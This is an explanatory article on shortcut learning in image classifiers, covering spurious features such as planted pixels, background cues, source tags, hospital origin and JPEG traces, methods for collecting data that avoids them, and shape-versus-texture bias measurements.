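Memorisation makes the problem worse, but the problem also occurs without it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network that receives new examples at every step, so memorising old ones would not help. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ. When a simpler spurious feature is also present, the network can no longer learn this rule from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough.

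### One pixel in CIFAR-10

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested whether CNNs would still learn the objects in CIFAR-10 when the pictures also contained spurious features. They enlarged the pictures to 224×224 and added one of three marks. The first was a single pixel, whose position and colour varied slightly around typical values for the class. The second was a scattering of black and white specks over 3% to 6% of the picture, with a different rate for each class. The third was faint noise that changed the average brightness by an amount specific to the class.

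They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test pictures had the same marks, but fell to about the 10% expected from guessing when they had none. ResNet-101 did somewhat better than that in the pixel test. When the team swapped the pixels or specks between classes, accuracy was at or below chance, because the networks tended to name the class that the mark belonged to. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) gave every picture in a class exactly the same mark. Swapping the marks reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to zero.

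VGG-16 came to depend on the pixel even when it had already learned to recognise the objects. It reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but after further training with the pixel, it was close to chance on pictures without it. In another test, only three of the ten classes had the pixel. The network learned to recognise the objects in the other seven classes, classifying almost 90% of those pictures correctly. On the three classes with the pixel, it scored nearly 100%, but fell below chance when the pixel was missing.

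In these experiments, the mark was at least as reliable as the object, so preferring the object would not have lowered the loss. Malhotra and colleagues therefore also planted the pixel in only some of the pictures. With the pixel in 90% of the training pictures, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, against 90% for a network that had never seen the pixel. The fading weights may explain part of this gap. Once the network can identify the class from the pixel, pictures that contain it have little influence on training, and the network learns the objects mainly from the remaining 5,000 or so.

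In a VGG-16 trained from random weights at 32×32, the single pixel had much the same effect, but the specks had less. If the speck rates of the ten classes are evenly spaced, neighbouring classes differ by about 167 specks at 224×224, with a standard deviation of 46 between pictures. At 32×32, they differ by only 3.4 specks, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so the counts overlap heavily. When the team increased the differences between the classes, the network relied on the specks again.

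Replacing the first layer with fixed edge filters that blocked very fine detail made the network much less dependent on the pixel and the specks. But accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from about 95% to 70%, partly because this network worked in greyscale. Malhotra and colleagues point out that a coarser spurious feature would still pass through the filters.

### How people differ

People often ignore a predictive feature. Malhotra and Bowers cite a 1988 experiment in which people recognised objects as quickly and accurately from line drawings as from colour photographs, even when colour helped to identify the object. In another study from that year, two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults learned the name of a new object and then applied it to other objects based mainly on their shape, rather than their size or texture.

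The comparison between people and the networks is indirect, because neither paper trained people on the marked pictures. People might miss one odd pixel among 50,176 because it is hard to see. Their years of practice with objects might also explain the difference. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, but they stopped using what they had learned once the pixel was available.

### Simplicity bias

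In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that training favours the simplest feature that predicts the class. They measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. One brightness threshold separates a dark table from a white one, but the grey-circle task described earlier needs several because one class covers three separate ranges of brightness.

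In one test, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 vehicle. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck. Four large CNNs, including ResNet50, classified these pictures perfectly. Their accuracy fell to chance when the digits were replaced at random, but didn't change when the vehicles were. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were learnable.

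The digits were slightly more reliable than the vehicles, so this test alone does not show that simplicity can outweigh reliability. In another test, the simple feature was right for 95% of the examples, while each complex feature was right for all of them but needed a boundary with six pieces. Small networks without convolution reached only 94–95% accuracy on new examples, and fell to 50% when the simple feature was randomised. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature. They also scored 98–100% on their training examples, above the 95% possible with the simple feature alone, which suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions.

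The definition is hard to apply to photographs because nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a lemon. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly artificial data for this reason.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the class, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. They created examples with two features, each of which could separate the classes with one straight boundary, so both were equally simple by the measure of Shah and colleagues. Networks still favoured the feature whose values the team had scaled up. When the team scaled up a feature enough, it influenced the network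 more than its reliability justified, even though it was right 85% of the time and the other feature was right 90% of the time. This bias grew with the number of layers, and linear models had almost none.

The team then tested a ResNet18 on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour partly predicted the class. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor.

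For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the team derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's strength and μ depends on its predictivity ρ:

ρ = ½ × (1 + erf(μ / √2))

Here erf is the error function from statistics. A feature that is right 95% of the time has μ = 1.64, and one that is right 99% of the time has μ = 2.33. If bad lighting made the fruit's colour only 99% reliable, the table would dominate once it was about 1.4 times as strong as the colour. The rule predicts which feature the network relies on more, but not how much more.

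On Waterbirds, a ResNet18's accuracy depended more on the background than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds improved when the bird was made larger, or when patches or colour were removed from the background. Cropping tightly around the fruit should help in the same way.

For these photographs, Hermann and colleagues inferred a feature's availability from the part of the model's reliance on it that predictivity could not explain, so they could not have used availability to predict that reliance in advance. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability directly, but its measure rose when the spurious feature matched the class more often, so availability and predictivity are hard to separate in practice.

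### When a network abandons a spurious feature

A network may rely on a spurious feature only temporarily. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports this for handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the class. The network learned the colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, attribute such delays to weight decay. In their account, the network first finds a solution with large weights that uses the spurious feature. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network reaches a solution with smaller ones that uses the real feature. The number of steps is roughly

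T ≈ 1 / (η × λ) × ln(V_spurious / V_real)

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay, and each V the sum of the squared weights in that solution. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a ratio of 3 between the two sums, T is about 11,000 steps. That is 56 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 256. With weight decay ten times weaker, it would be 560 passes, so a typical training run would end too early. Very strong weight decay would stop the network from learning anything well.

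Truong and Truong tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with a coloured border four pixels wide, which covers 44% of a 32×32 picture. They trained a six-layer CNN with about 288,000 weights and varied how often the border's colour matched the class:

| Border matches the class | Accuracy on pictures without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The network learned a good deal about the objects when 5% of the training images were exceptions, but nothing useful when there were none.

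The evidence for the role of weight decay is weaker. In single runs of ResNet18, a medium strength gave the best accuracy without borders, as predicted, but the six-layer CNN did best with weak weight decay. The delay on CIFAR-10 did not follow the formula. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength. The paper also contradicts itself by defining the spurious solution as the one with larger weights, then assuming that it has smaller weights when explaining why the network finds it first.

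### Comparing the explanations

According to all three explanations, reliability alone does not determine which feature a network learns. They differ on what else matters: the shape of the boundary, the strength of the feature in the input, or the size of the weights and the length of training.

The two colours are equally simple, so simplicity cannot explain the preference for the larger of two coloured shapes. Training also favoured a single pixel over whole objects, which size cannot explain, though the pixel's near-perfect reliability may. Shah and colleagues found networks that ignored complex features completely, whereas the six-layer CNN still learned about objects when the border indicated the correct class 95% of the time. Networks trained on photographs may therefore be less likely to rely entirely on one feature when some images are exceptions to it.

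None of these accounts can reliably predict which feature a classifier will rely on in a new collection of photographs. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) calls this an open question. It also found that the whole network contributes to reliance on spurious features. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers by losing information about the real one.

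### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

An overfitted network does well on its training pictures and worse on new pictures from the same source. A network that relies on a spurious feature can do equally well on both. Here are four idealised networks for the lemons and limes:

| What the network learned | Training pictures | New pictures, same shoot | New pictures, random tables |
|---|---|---|---|
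| The fruit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The table | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| The table and 50 memorised exceptions | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| Every training picture by heart | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last network has overfitted badly. The third looks like a good classifier with slight overfitting, although it knows nothing general about fruit.

The usual remedies for overfitting do not reliably help. Even with 10,000 pictures taken in the same way, the table would still indicate the right class 95% of the time. When Malhotra and colleagues planted the pixel in only some of the training pictures, penalising large weights, another standard remedy, lowered accuracy on clean pictures further.

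Memorisation can also be harmless. Bayat and colleagues showed in a small regression task that a model can learn the true rule and memorise only the errors in the training labels, with little effect on its predictions for new examples. If someone mislabelled a few limes as lemons, a network that had learned to tell the two fruits apart could memorise those pictures and still classify new ones correctly.

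## Collecting pictures that do not give the class away

If every lemon lies on wood and every lime on white, the background gives the class away. This is a fault in the pictures that the photographer could have prevented. Spurious features can come from the scene and its lighting, marks on the picture, the place where it was taken, the camera, or the file format.

### Scene and lighting

The best-known example of a spurious feature is a story that probably never happened. An army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs of woods. The network does well on pictures held back from training but fails on a new batch. Someone then notices that the photographer took the tank pictures in one kind of weather and the pictures of empty woods in another, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

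Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected about twenty versions, which contradict each other on almost every detail:

| Year | One set of pictures | The other set | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Tanks, sunny day | Empty woods, cloudy day | Shadows |
| 1998 | Tanks, cloudy day | Empty woods, sunny day | Colour of the sky |
| 2002 | Enemy tanks, blurred spy photographs | Friendly tanks, blue sky | Clear or hazy picture |
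| 2011 | Tanks, one roll of film | Empty woods, a roll developed differently | Total brightness |
| 2012 | Tanks, morning | Empty range, afternoon | Angle of the shadows |

The 1992 version comes from an article in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a legend. Hubert repeated it in a book that year without calling it one. No version cites a report of the experiment, and Branwen and others searched for more than five years without finding one.

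Branwen did find two possible origins. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. Their method reduced the pictures to edges, which removes overall brightness. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk on a tank-detecting network about fifty years earlier and had suggested that the network was only telling sunny pictures from cloudy ones.

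Branwen suspects that Fredkin was commenting on Kanal's work, and that people who retold the exchange turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding. Even if that guess is wrong, the story is probably a legend, because it has no known original source and its versions contradict each other. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, still lists the story as Incident 29, with Branwen's page among its reports.

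A very similar mistake did happen to Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Branwen quotes. His team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. The specimens were in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

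Another well-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) built it that way on purpose in *Why Should I Trust You?*, though some people retell it as an accident. They hand-picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

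To find out whether people would notice, the team showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier was right about eight pictures and wrong about two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures again, with the parts that had most influenced each answer highlighted.

| | Before the highlighting | After |
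|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment can't show how often a network learns a background by accident, because the team deliberately trained this one to do so. But more than half of the students looked at the errors and did not mention the snow, so looking through a classifier's mistakes is not a reliable safeguard.

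It is safer to arrange the photography so that the scene carries no information about the class. Suppose someone photographs lemons on three days and limes on three other days. A property that varies from day to day like a coin toss, such as sun or cloud, separates the two fruits perfectly with a probability of 2 / 2⁶, or 1 in 32. If 20 such properties vary independently, the chance that at least one of them separates the fruits is

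1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47%

Photographing both fruits every day, in random order, changes this figure, but taking more pictures on each day does not. Dietterich advises randomising the order even without knowing what might otherwise go wrong.

### Marks on the picture

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a line of text naming the copyright holder, at or near the lower left corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that a program gathered the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had such tags. The organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition overlooked the tags for years.

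*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC pictures. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the small patterns in each part of the picture, and the other was a CNN pretrained on ImageNet. When the team removed the source tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the CNN.

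The test scores for horses gave no sign of this difference. The measure was average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every picture of the class above all the others:

| | Fisher vectors | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Average of 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The older method was 12 points behind on average but almost level on horses. When a weak classifier does unusually well on one class, that class's pictures are worth checking for a mark, such as a tag, that gives the class away. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of including at least one tagged picture.

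Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the CNN ignored the tag because it had already learned from ImageNet what horses and similar animals look like. However, *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes another neural network that gave high scores to the tags, as well as to bars, grids and fences. It was trained to separate the PASCAL VOC horses from ImageNet pictures.

The CNN that ignored the tags had learned a different mark, which the team had added while preparing the pictures. To make each photograph square, their program repeated the pixels along its border. For aeroplanes this mostly produced bands of plain blue, and the CNN used these to identify aeroplanes. The team missed this when they inspected individual pictures, and found it only after a program grouped pictures by the regions that influenced the CNN's answer. Cropping photographs to a square avoids the bands,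 but is suitable only if the object stays in the frame.

Marks also matter in medical pictures, because doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before photographing or removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a CNN trained on more than 120,000 pictures and approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer), each with and without ink, and then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

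| Pictures | Melanomas recognised | Harmless moles called melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| With ink, cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. Since the moles were the same in both sets, differences between patients can't explain the increase. The cropped pictures gave better results than the pictures that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. Perhaps it also removed other distractions or made the mole larger in the frame.

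The team suggests that ink was more common on melanomas in the training pictures, but did not check this. Branwen objects that the ink may be useful information, because doctors mark the moles that worry them, and a network that uses the ink might do better in a real clinic. That is possible, but doctors who want a second opinion gain little from a network that repeats their own suspicion.

For the fruit classifier, the equivalent mark might be a shop sticker that appears only on the bananas. The photographer can peel the stickers off or put similar ones on all three kinds of fruit. Cropping can remove a mark beside the fruit, but it leaves a sticker on the skin in the picture.

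### Place of origin

A collection can give the class away even if nobody can see a difference between its pictures. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common at one of them:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
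|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A CNN trained only to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH pictures and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai pictures. A network trained on a mixed collection can therefore easily become more likely to predict pneumonia when an X-ray looks as if it comes from Mount Sinai.

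The size of this advantage follows from the numbers of pictures. Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai picture a high score and every NIH picture a low one. If ties count as half, its AUC (the measure used earlier for mammograms) is

AUC = (share of pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai + share of other cases from NIH) / 2

Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH supplied 79.9% of the others. A rule that predicts pneumonia only from where the X-ray came from would therefore have an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule on the test pictures.

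They then trained CNNs to detect pneumonia, using pictures from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. These are the AUCs on test pictures:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual systems, where knowing an image's origin does not help. Networks trained on one source scored about the same, so most of the apparent improvement came from telling the hospitals apart.

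Mixing sources was not harmful in itself, since the network trained on both also had the highest score at Indiana. But that score is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

To isolate the effect of unequal disease rates, the team assembled training collections with 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was the same in both systems, the network did about equally well on mixed test pictures and on pictures from Indiana. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system, its score rose on the mixed test pictures but not on those from Indiana.

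The problem is worst when every positive picture comes from one collection and every negative picture from another, because a classifier can then reach an AUC of 1 by detecting origin alone. Early in the pandemic, COVID-19 classifiers were vulnerable to this because researchers had to combine X-rays from whatever collections they could find. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in 2021 that such classifiers could use confounding factors instead of signs of the disease.

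Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans, which the X-ray should not reveal. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a study of arthritis, and Health Imaging reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Dartmouth Health, where the team works, the networks used differences such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. Attempts to remove these differences helped only slightly, because the networks then learned other hidden patterns.

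Fairly small differences between clinics could produce such scores. If half the patients drink beer at one clinic and a fifth do at another of the same size, the first clinic has 71% of the drinkers and the second has 62% of the non-drinkers. A model that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.66. Sex and body size may also contribute, since they affect the knee and may be correlated with diet.

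A simple table can reveal this problem before any training. Suppose the fruit collection has 200 pictures of each fruit from three sources:

| Source | Lemons | Limes | Bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own kitchen | 150 | 40 | 60 |
| Market stall | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Online shop | 30 | 140 | 40 |

The ceiling formula used earlier for colour and outline also works for sources. A classifier that recognises only the source does best by naming the most common fruit from each, and gets (150 + 100 + 140) / 600 = 65% right, compared with 33% from guessing. This falls to 33% only if each source has equal numbers of the three fruits. Discarding pictures to balance them would leave only 40 + 20 + 30 = 90 of each fruit, so photographing more of the scarcer combinations of fruit and source is better. The sources can contribute different numbers of pictures.

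### Camera and file

Pictures can also differ in ways that people rarely notice. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail within blocks of 8×8 pixels. A quality setting controls how much it discards, and another controls whether it stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

*Invisible Shortcuts* tested whether networks learn such traces. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 quality levels with two colour settings to get 22 JPEG settings, and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They recompressed the training pictures with different strengths of link between class and setting, and trained a ResNet50 at each strength. At a strength of 80%, for example, 80% of the pictures had their class's setting and the rest had a random one.

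The JPEG setting alone could not identify a class, because 1,000 classes shared only 22 settings. A classifier that recognised nothing else would be right at most 2.2% of the time, but it could still use the setting to narrow the choice to about 45 classes.

The networks learned the JPEG settings. As the strength increased, accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule. Accuracy on unmodified pictures did not fall noticeably at low strengths but fell a lot at high ones. When the team plotted the network's internal representations of pictures from two classes at 100% strength, the pictures formed groups by JPEG setting and the classes were almost completely mixed.

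Networks trained with a strong link between class and JPEG setting also became better at encoding how much a picture had been resized, and even the make of the camera. Tying the amount of resizing to the class had similar effects, and the results were similar for vision transformers and a CNN. Linking the setting completely to some classes affected the networks more than linking it partly to all of them, which suggests that every class needs some pictures with a different setting.

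In the original ImageNet, the link between class and JPEG setting is weak. The team measured an association of 0.047. In their experiment this measure roughly equalled the strength, so the natural link is comparable to a strength of about 5%, which was too weak to reduce accuracy noticeably. A small project could easily have a much stronger link, for example if someone downloads all the limes from one website and photographs the lemons with a phone.

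The team then tried to make networks trained on the original ImageNet less sensitive to these traces. One method was to randomly blur some training pictures, shift their colours (colour jitter) or convert them to greyscale. Blur alone made the network less sensitive to JPEG compression and resizing, but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Using all three changes made it less sensitive to the camera as well.

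The other method works on a trained network. It adds one linear layer and trains it in alternation with a classifier that predicts the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The layer learns to prevent this prediction while changing the network's features as little as possible.

To measure a network's sensitivity to JPEG settings, the team classified each test picture by finding the training pictures most similar to it. They did this once when only training pictures from its own class shared its JPEG setting, and once when only those from other classes did. The gap between the two accuracies would be zero for a network that ignored the setting. They tested resizing in the same way, and used a similar test for smartphones and digital cameras.

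| Method | Accuracy | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Blur, colour jitter and greyscale | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The changes to the training pictures roughly halved the gaps. They lowered accuracy by 0.9 points but raised it on ImageNet sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. These figures come from pictures where the natural link with class was weak, so they are not evidence that blurring would fix a network if every class had its own JPEG setting.

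For the fruit classifier, greyscale and strong colour jitter would do more harm than good, because the network needs colour to tell lemons from limes. Blur and small changes in brightness are safer.

Shrinking the pictures should also remove many of these traces. When a program reduces a 448×448 photograph to 32×32 by averaging, an 8×8 JPEG block becomes about half a pixel wide. But saving the small picture as a JPEG creates 16 new blocks, which a lossless format such as PNG avoids.

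Using a single camera does not completely solve the problem. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* examined two photoacoustic devices, which make images from the sound tissue gives off when light pulses heat it. Models could use differences between the devices as shortcuts. According to the paper, a single device can also change over time, through wear, repairs or software updates. The risk is greatest when researchers record one group of patients after another. Similarly, if a phone updates after the lemons are photographed but before the limes are, the update could leave a trace that a classifier uses to tell them apart.

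Using artificial pictures does not avoid the problem either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. The network was about as sensitive to JPEG compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs, perhaps because the generator reproduces traces from its own training pictures.

### A checklist for a new collection

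1. Photograph every class in every setting, in random order.
2. Record the source of each picture.
3. Split the data by source, not by picture.
4. Train a classifier on pictures with the object blanked out, and check whether it beats chance.

Three fruits on four surfaces in three kinds of light make 36 combinations, so 15 pictures of each give a collection of 540. If one combination is impossible, dropping that surface or light for all three fruits is better than leaving the combination out for only one.

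The record for each picture should include the date, place, photographer, camera and any editing software, or the website for a downloaded picture. It should also identify the individual fruit. If someone takes 25 pictures of each lemon and puts a random fifth of all the pictures in the test set, the same lemon will almost always be in both the training and test sets. The network can then score well by remembering individual lemons. Zech and colleagues avoided this with X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai by keeping all of each patient's X-rays in the same set.

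Splitting by source means testing on a kitchen, camera or website that supplied no training pictures. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* recommends this for chest X-rays, because a test set from the same source measures only how well the network does on that source. The fruit classifier's three sources allow three training runs, each with a different source held out for testing. If the network scores much lower on the held-out source than on validation pictures from the training sources, it may be relying on features specific to those sources, although the held-out source may also be harder.

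In one online competition, participants had to identify fish from photographs taken on boats. According to Gidi Shperber, a participant whose account Branwen cites, pretrained CNNs seemed to solve the task almost at once but then failed on the competition's own validation pictures, because the kind of fish had been predictable from the boat.

Splitting by source can't reveal a spurious feature that all the sources share. If every photographer puts limes on a blue plate, a classifier that relies on the plate will do equally well on the held-out source. Blanking out the limes can catch this, because the classifier may still answer "lime" when only the plate is left.

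The shape of the blank area can itself give the class away. Painting over only the fruit's pixels leaves a silhouette, and a tight rectangle shows that bananas are long. A grey square of the same size in every picture, large enough to cover the longest banana, avoids both problems. The square should also cover the fruit's shadow and any coloured light the fruit reflects onto the table, because these come from the fruit and would make it seem that the background gives the class away when it does not.

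For this check, the training and test pictures should come from the same sources, because the aim is to find anything the network could learn from the collection. With three equally common fruits, guessing gives 33.3%. On 300 test pictures, the standard error is

√(0.333 × 0.667 / 300) = 2.7 points

A score above about 39% is therefore unlikely to be luck and means that the setting gives the class away. The source table and the classifier's correct answers can then help to identify which surface, camera or website is responsible. A score near 33% is weaker evidence that the setting does not give the class away, since a larger network or more pictures might still produce a higher score.

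The check also misses spurious features on the object itself. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays. Its scores showed no such signs for glaucoma, an eye disease, but it warns that a network may use the right part of the eye and still rely on the wrong feature there. The grey square would likewise cover a sticker on a banana, so someone still has to check the fruit itself for spurious features.

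## Measuring which cue the trained network uses

A dataset with no spurious features may still have more than one cue that separates the classes. Bananas differ from lemons in both outline and texture, so even perfect accuracy on ordinary test images does not show which cue a network uses to tell them apart.

Researchers have two main ways to measure which cue a network uses. They can put two conflicting cues in the same picture and record which one the network's answer matches, or they can weaken one cue at a time and measure how far accuracy falls. For standard ImageNet networks, the first method suggested that texture matters most, but the second suggested that the shape of an object's parts does.

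### Pictures with conflicting cues

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They used style transfer, in which a program adjusts a picture until its contours match one source image and its fine patterns match another. They made 1,280 pictures from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 classes such as bear, bottle, car and clock.

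For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. The team ignored all other answers and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so they could recognise each object and each texture separately. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but they may have made those errors because such pictures look very different from photographs. The team therefore gave more weight to the conflict test.

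When the texture of every ImageNet picture was replaced with the style of a randomly chosen painting, texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures reached a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design does not prevent it from using shape.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter than the small ones.

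The team traced part of the preference for texture to random cropping, which often cuts off some of an object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface. When they always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. They then went back to random cropping and added other changes, each row of this table keeping those above it:

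| Change to training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
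| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Colour distortion and blur raised the shape bias by 11 points without reducing accuracy, but the later changes did reduce accuracy. In both the first and last rows, nearly 40% of the answers matched neither the shape nor the texture, and the shape bias excludes these answers.

### Three faults in the conflict test

For several years, researchers relied on the belief that CNNs prefer texture. Burgert and colleagues argued in 2025 that the test behind this belief had favoured texture for networks and shape for people.

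One fault was that the texture sources contained more than texture. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many copies side by side, so the "texture" of a bottle included the contours of whole bottles. Style transfer also carried over the colours of the texture sources.

Another fault was that the texture covered the entire picture, while the shape occupied only part of it. A CNN combines evidence from all positions. If the shape affects 20 of the 49 positions in the last feature maps and the texture affects all 49, texture contributes more to the average even when the network responds equally strongly to both.

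The last fault was that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons probably don't explain the whole result, because people told by Geirhos and colleagues to answer by texture still gave many shape answers, although they used the icons too.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used the suppression operations described earlier (shuffled patches, smoothing and greyscale) instead of the conflict test. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 classes. Each person saw only one version of each picture, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of written class names.

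The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept. A 3×3 shuffle disrupts global shape, and a 6×6 shuffle also disrupts local shape.

| | Weights | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 25.6 million | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
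| ResNet50, modern training | 25.6 million | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 28.6 million | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 (small CNN) | 5.4 million | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| EfficientNet-B5 (CNN) | 30.0 million | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
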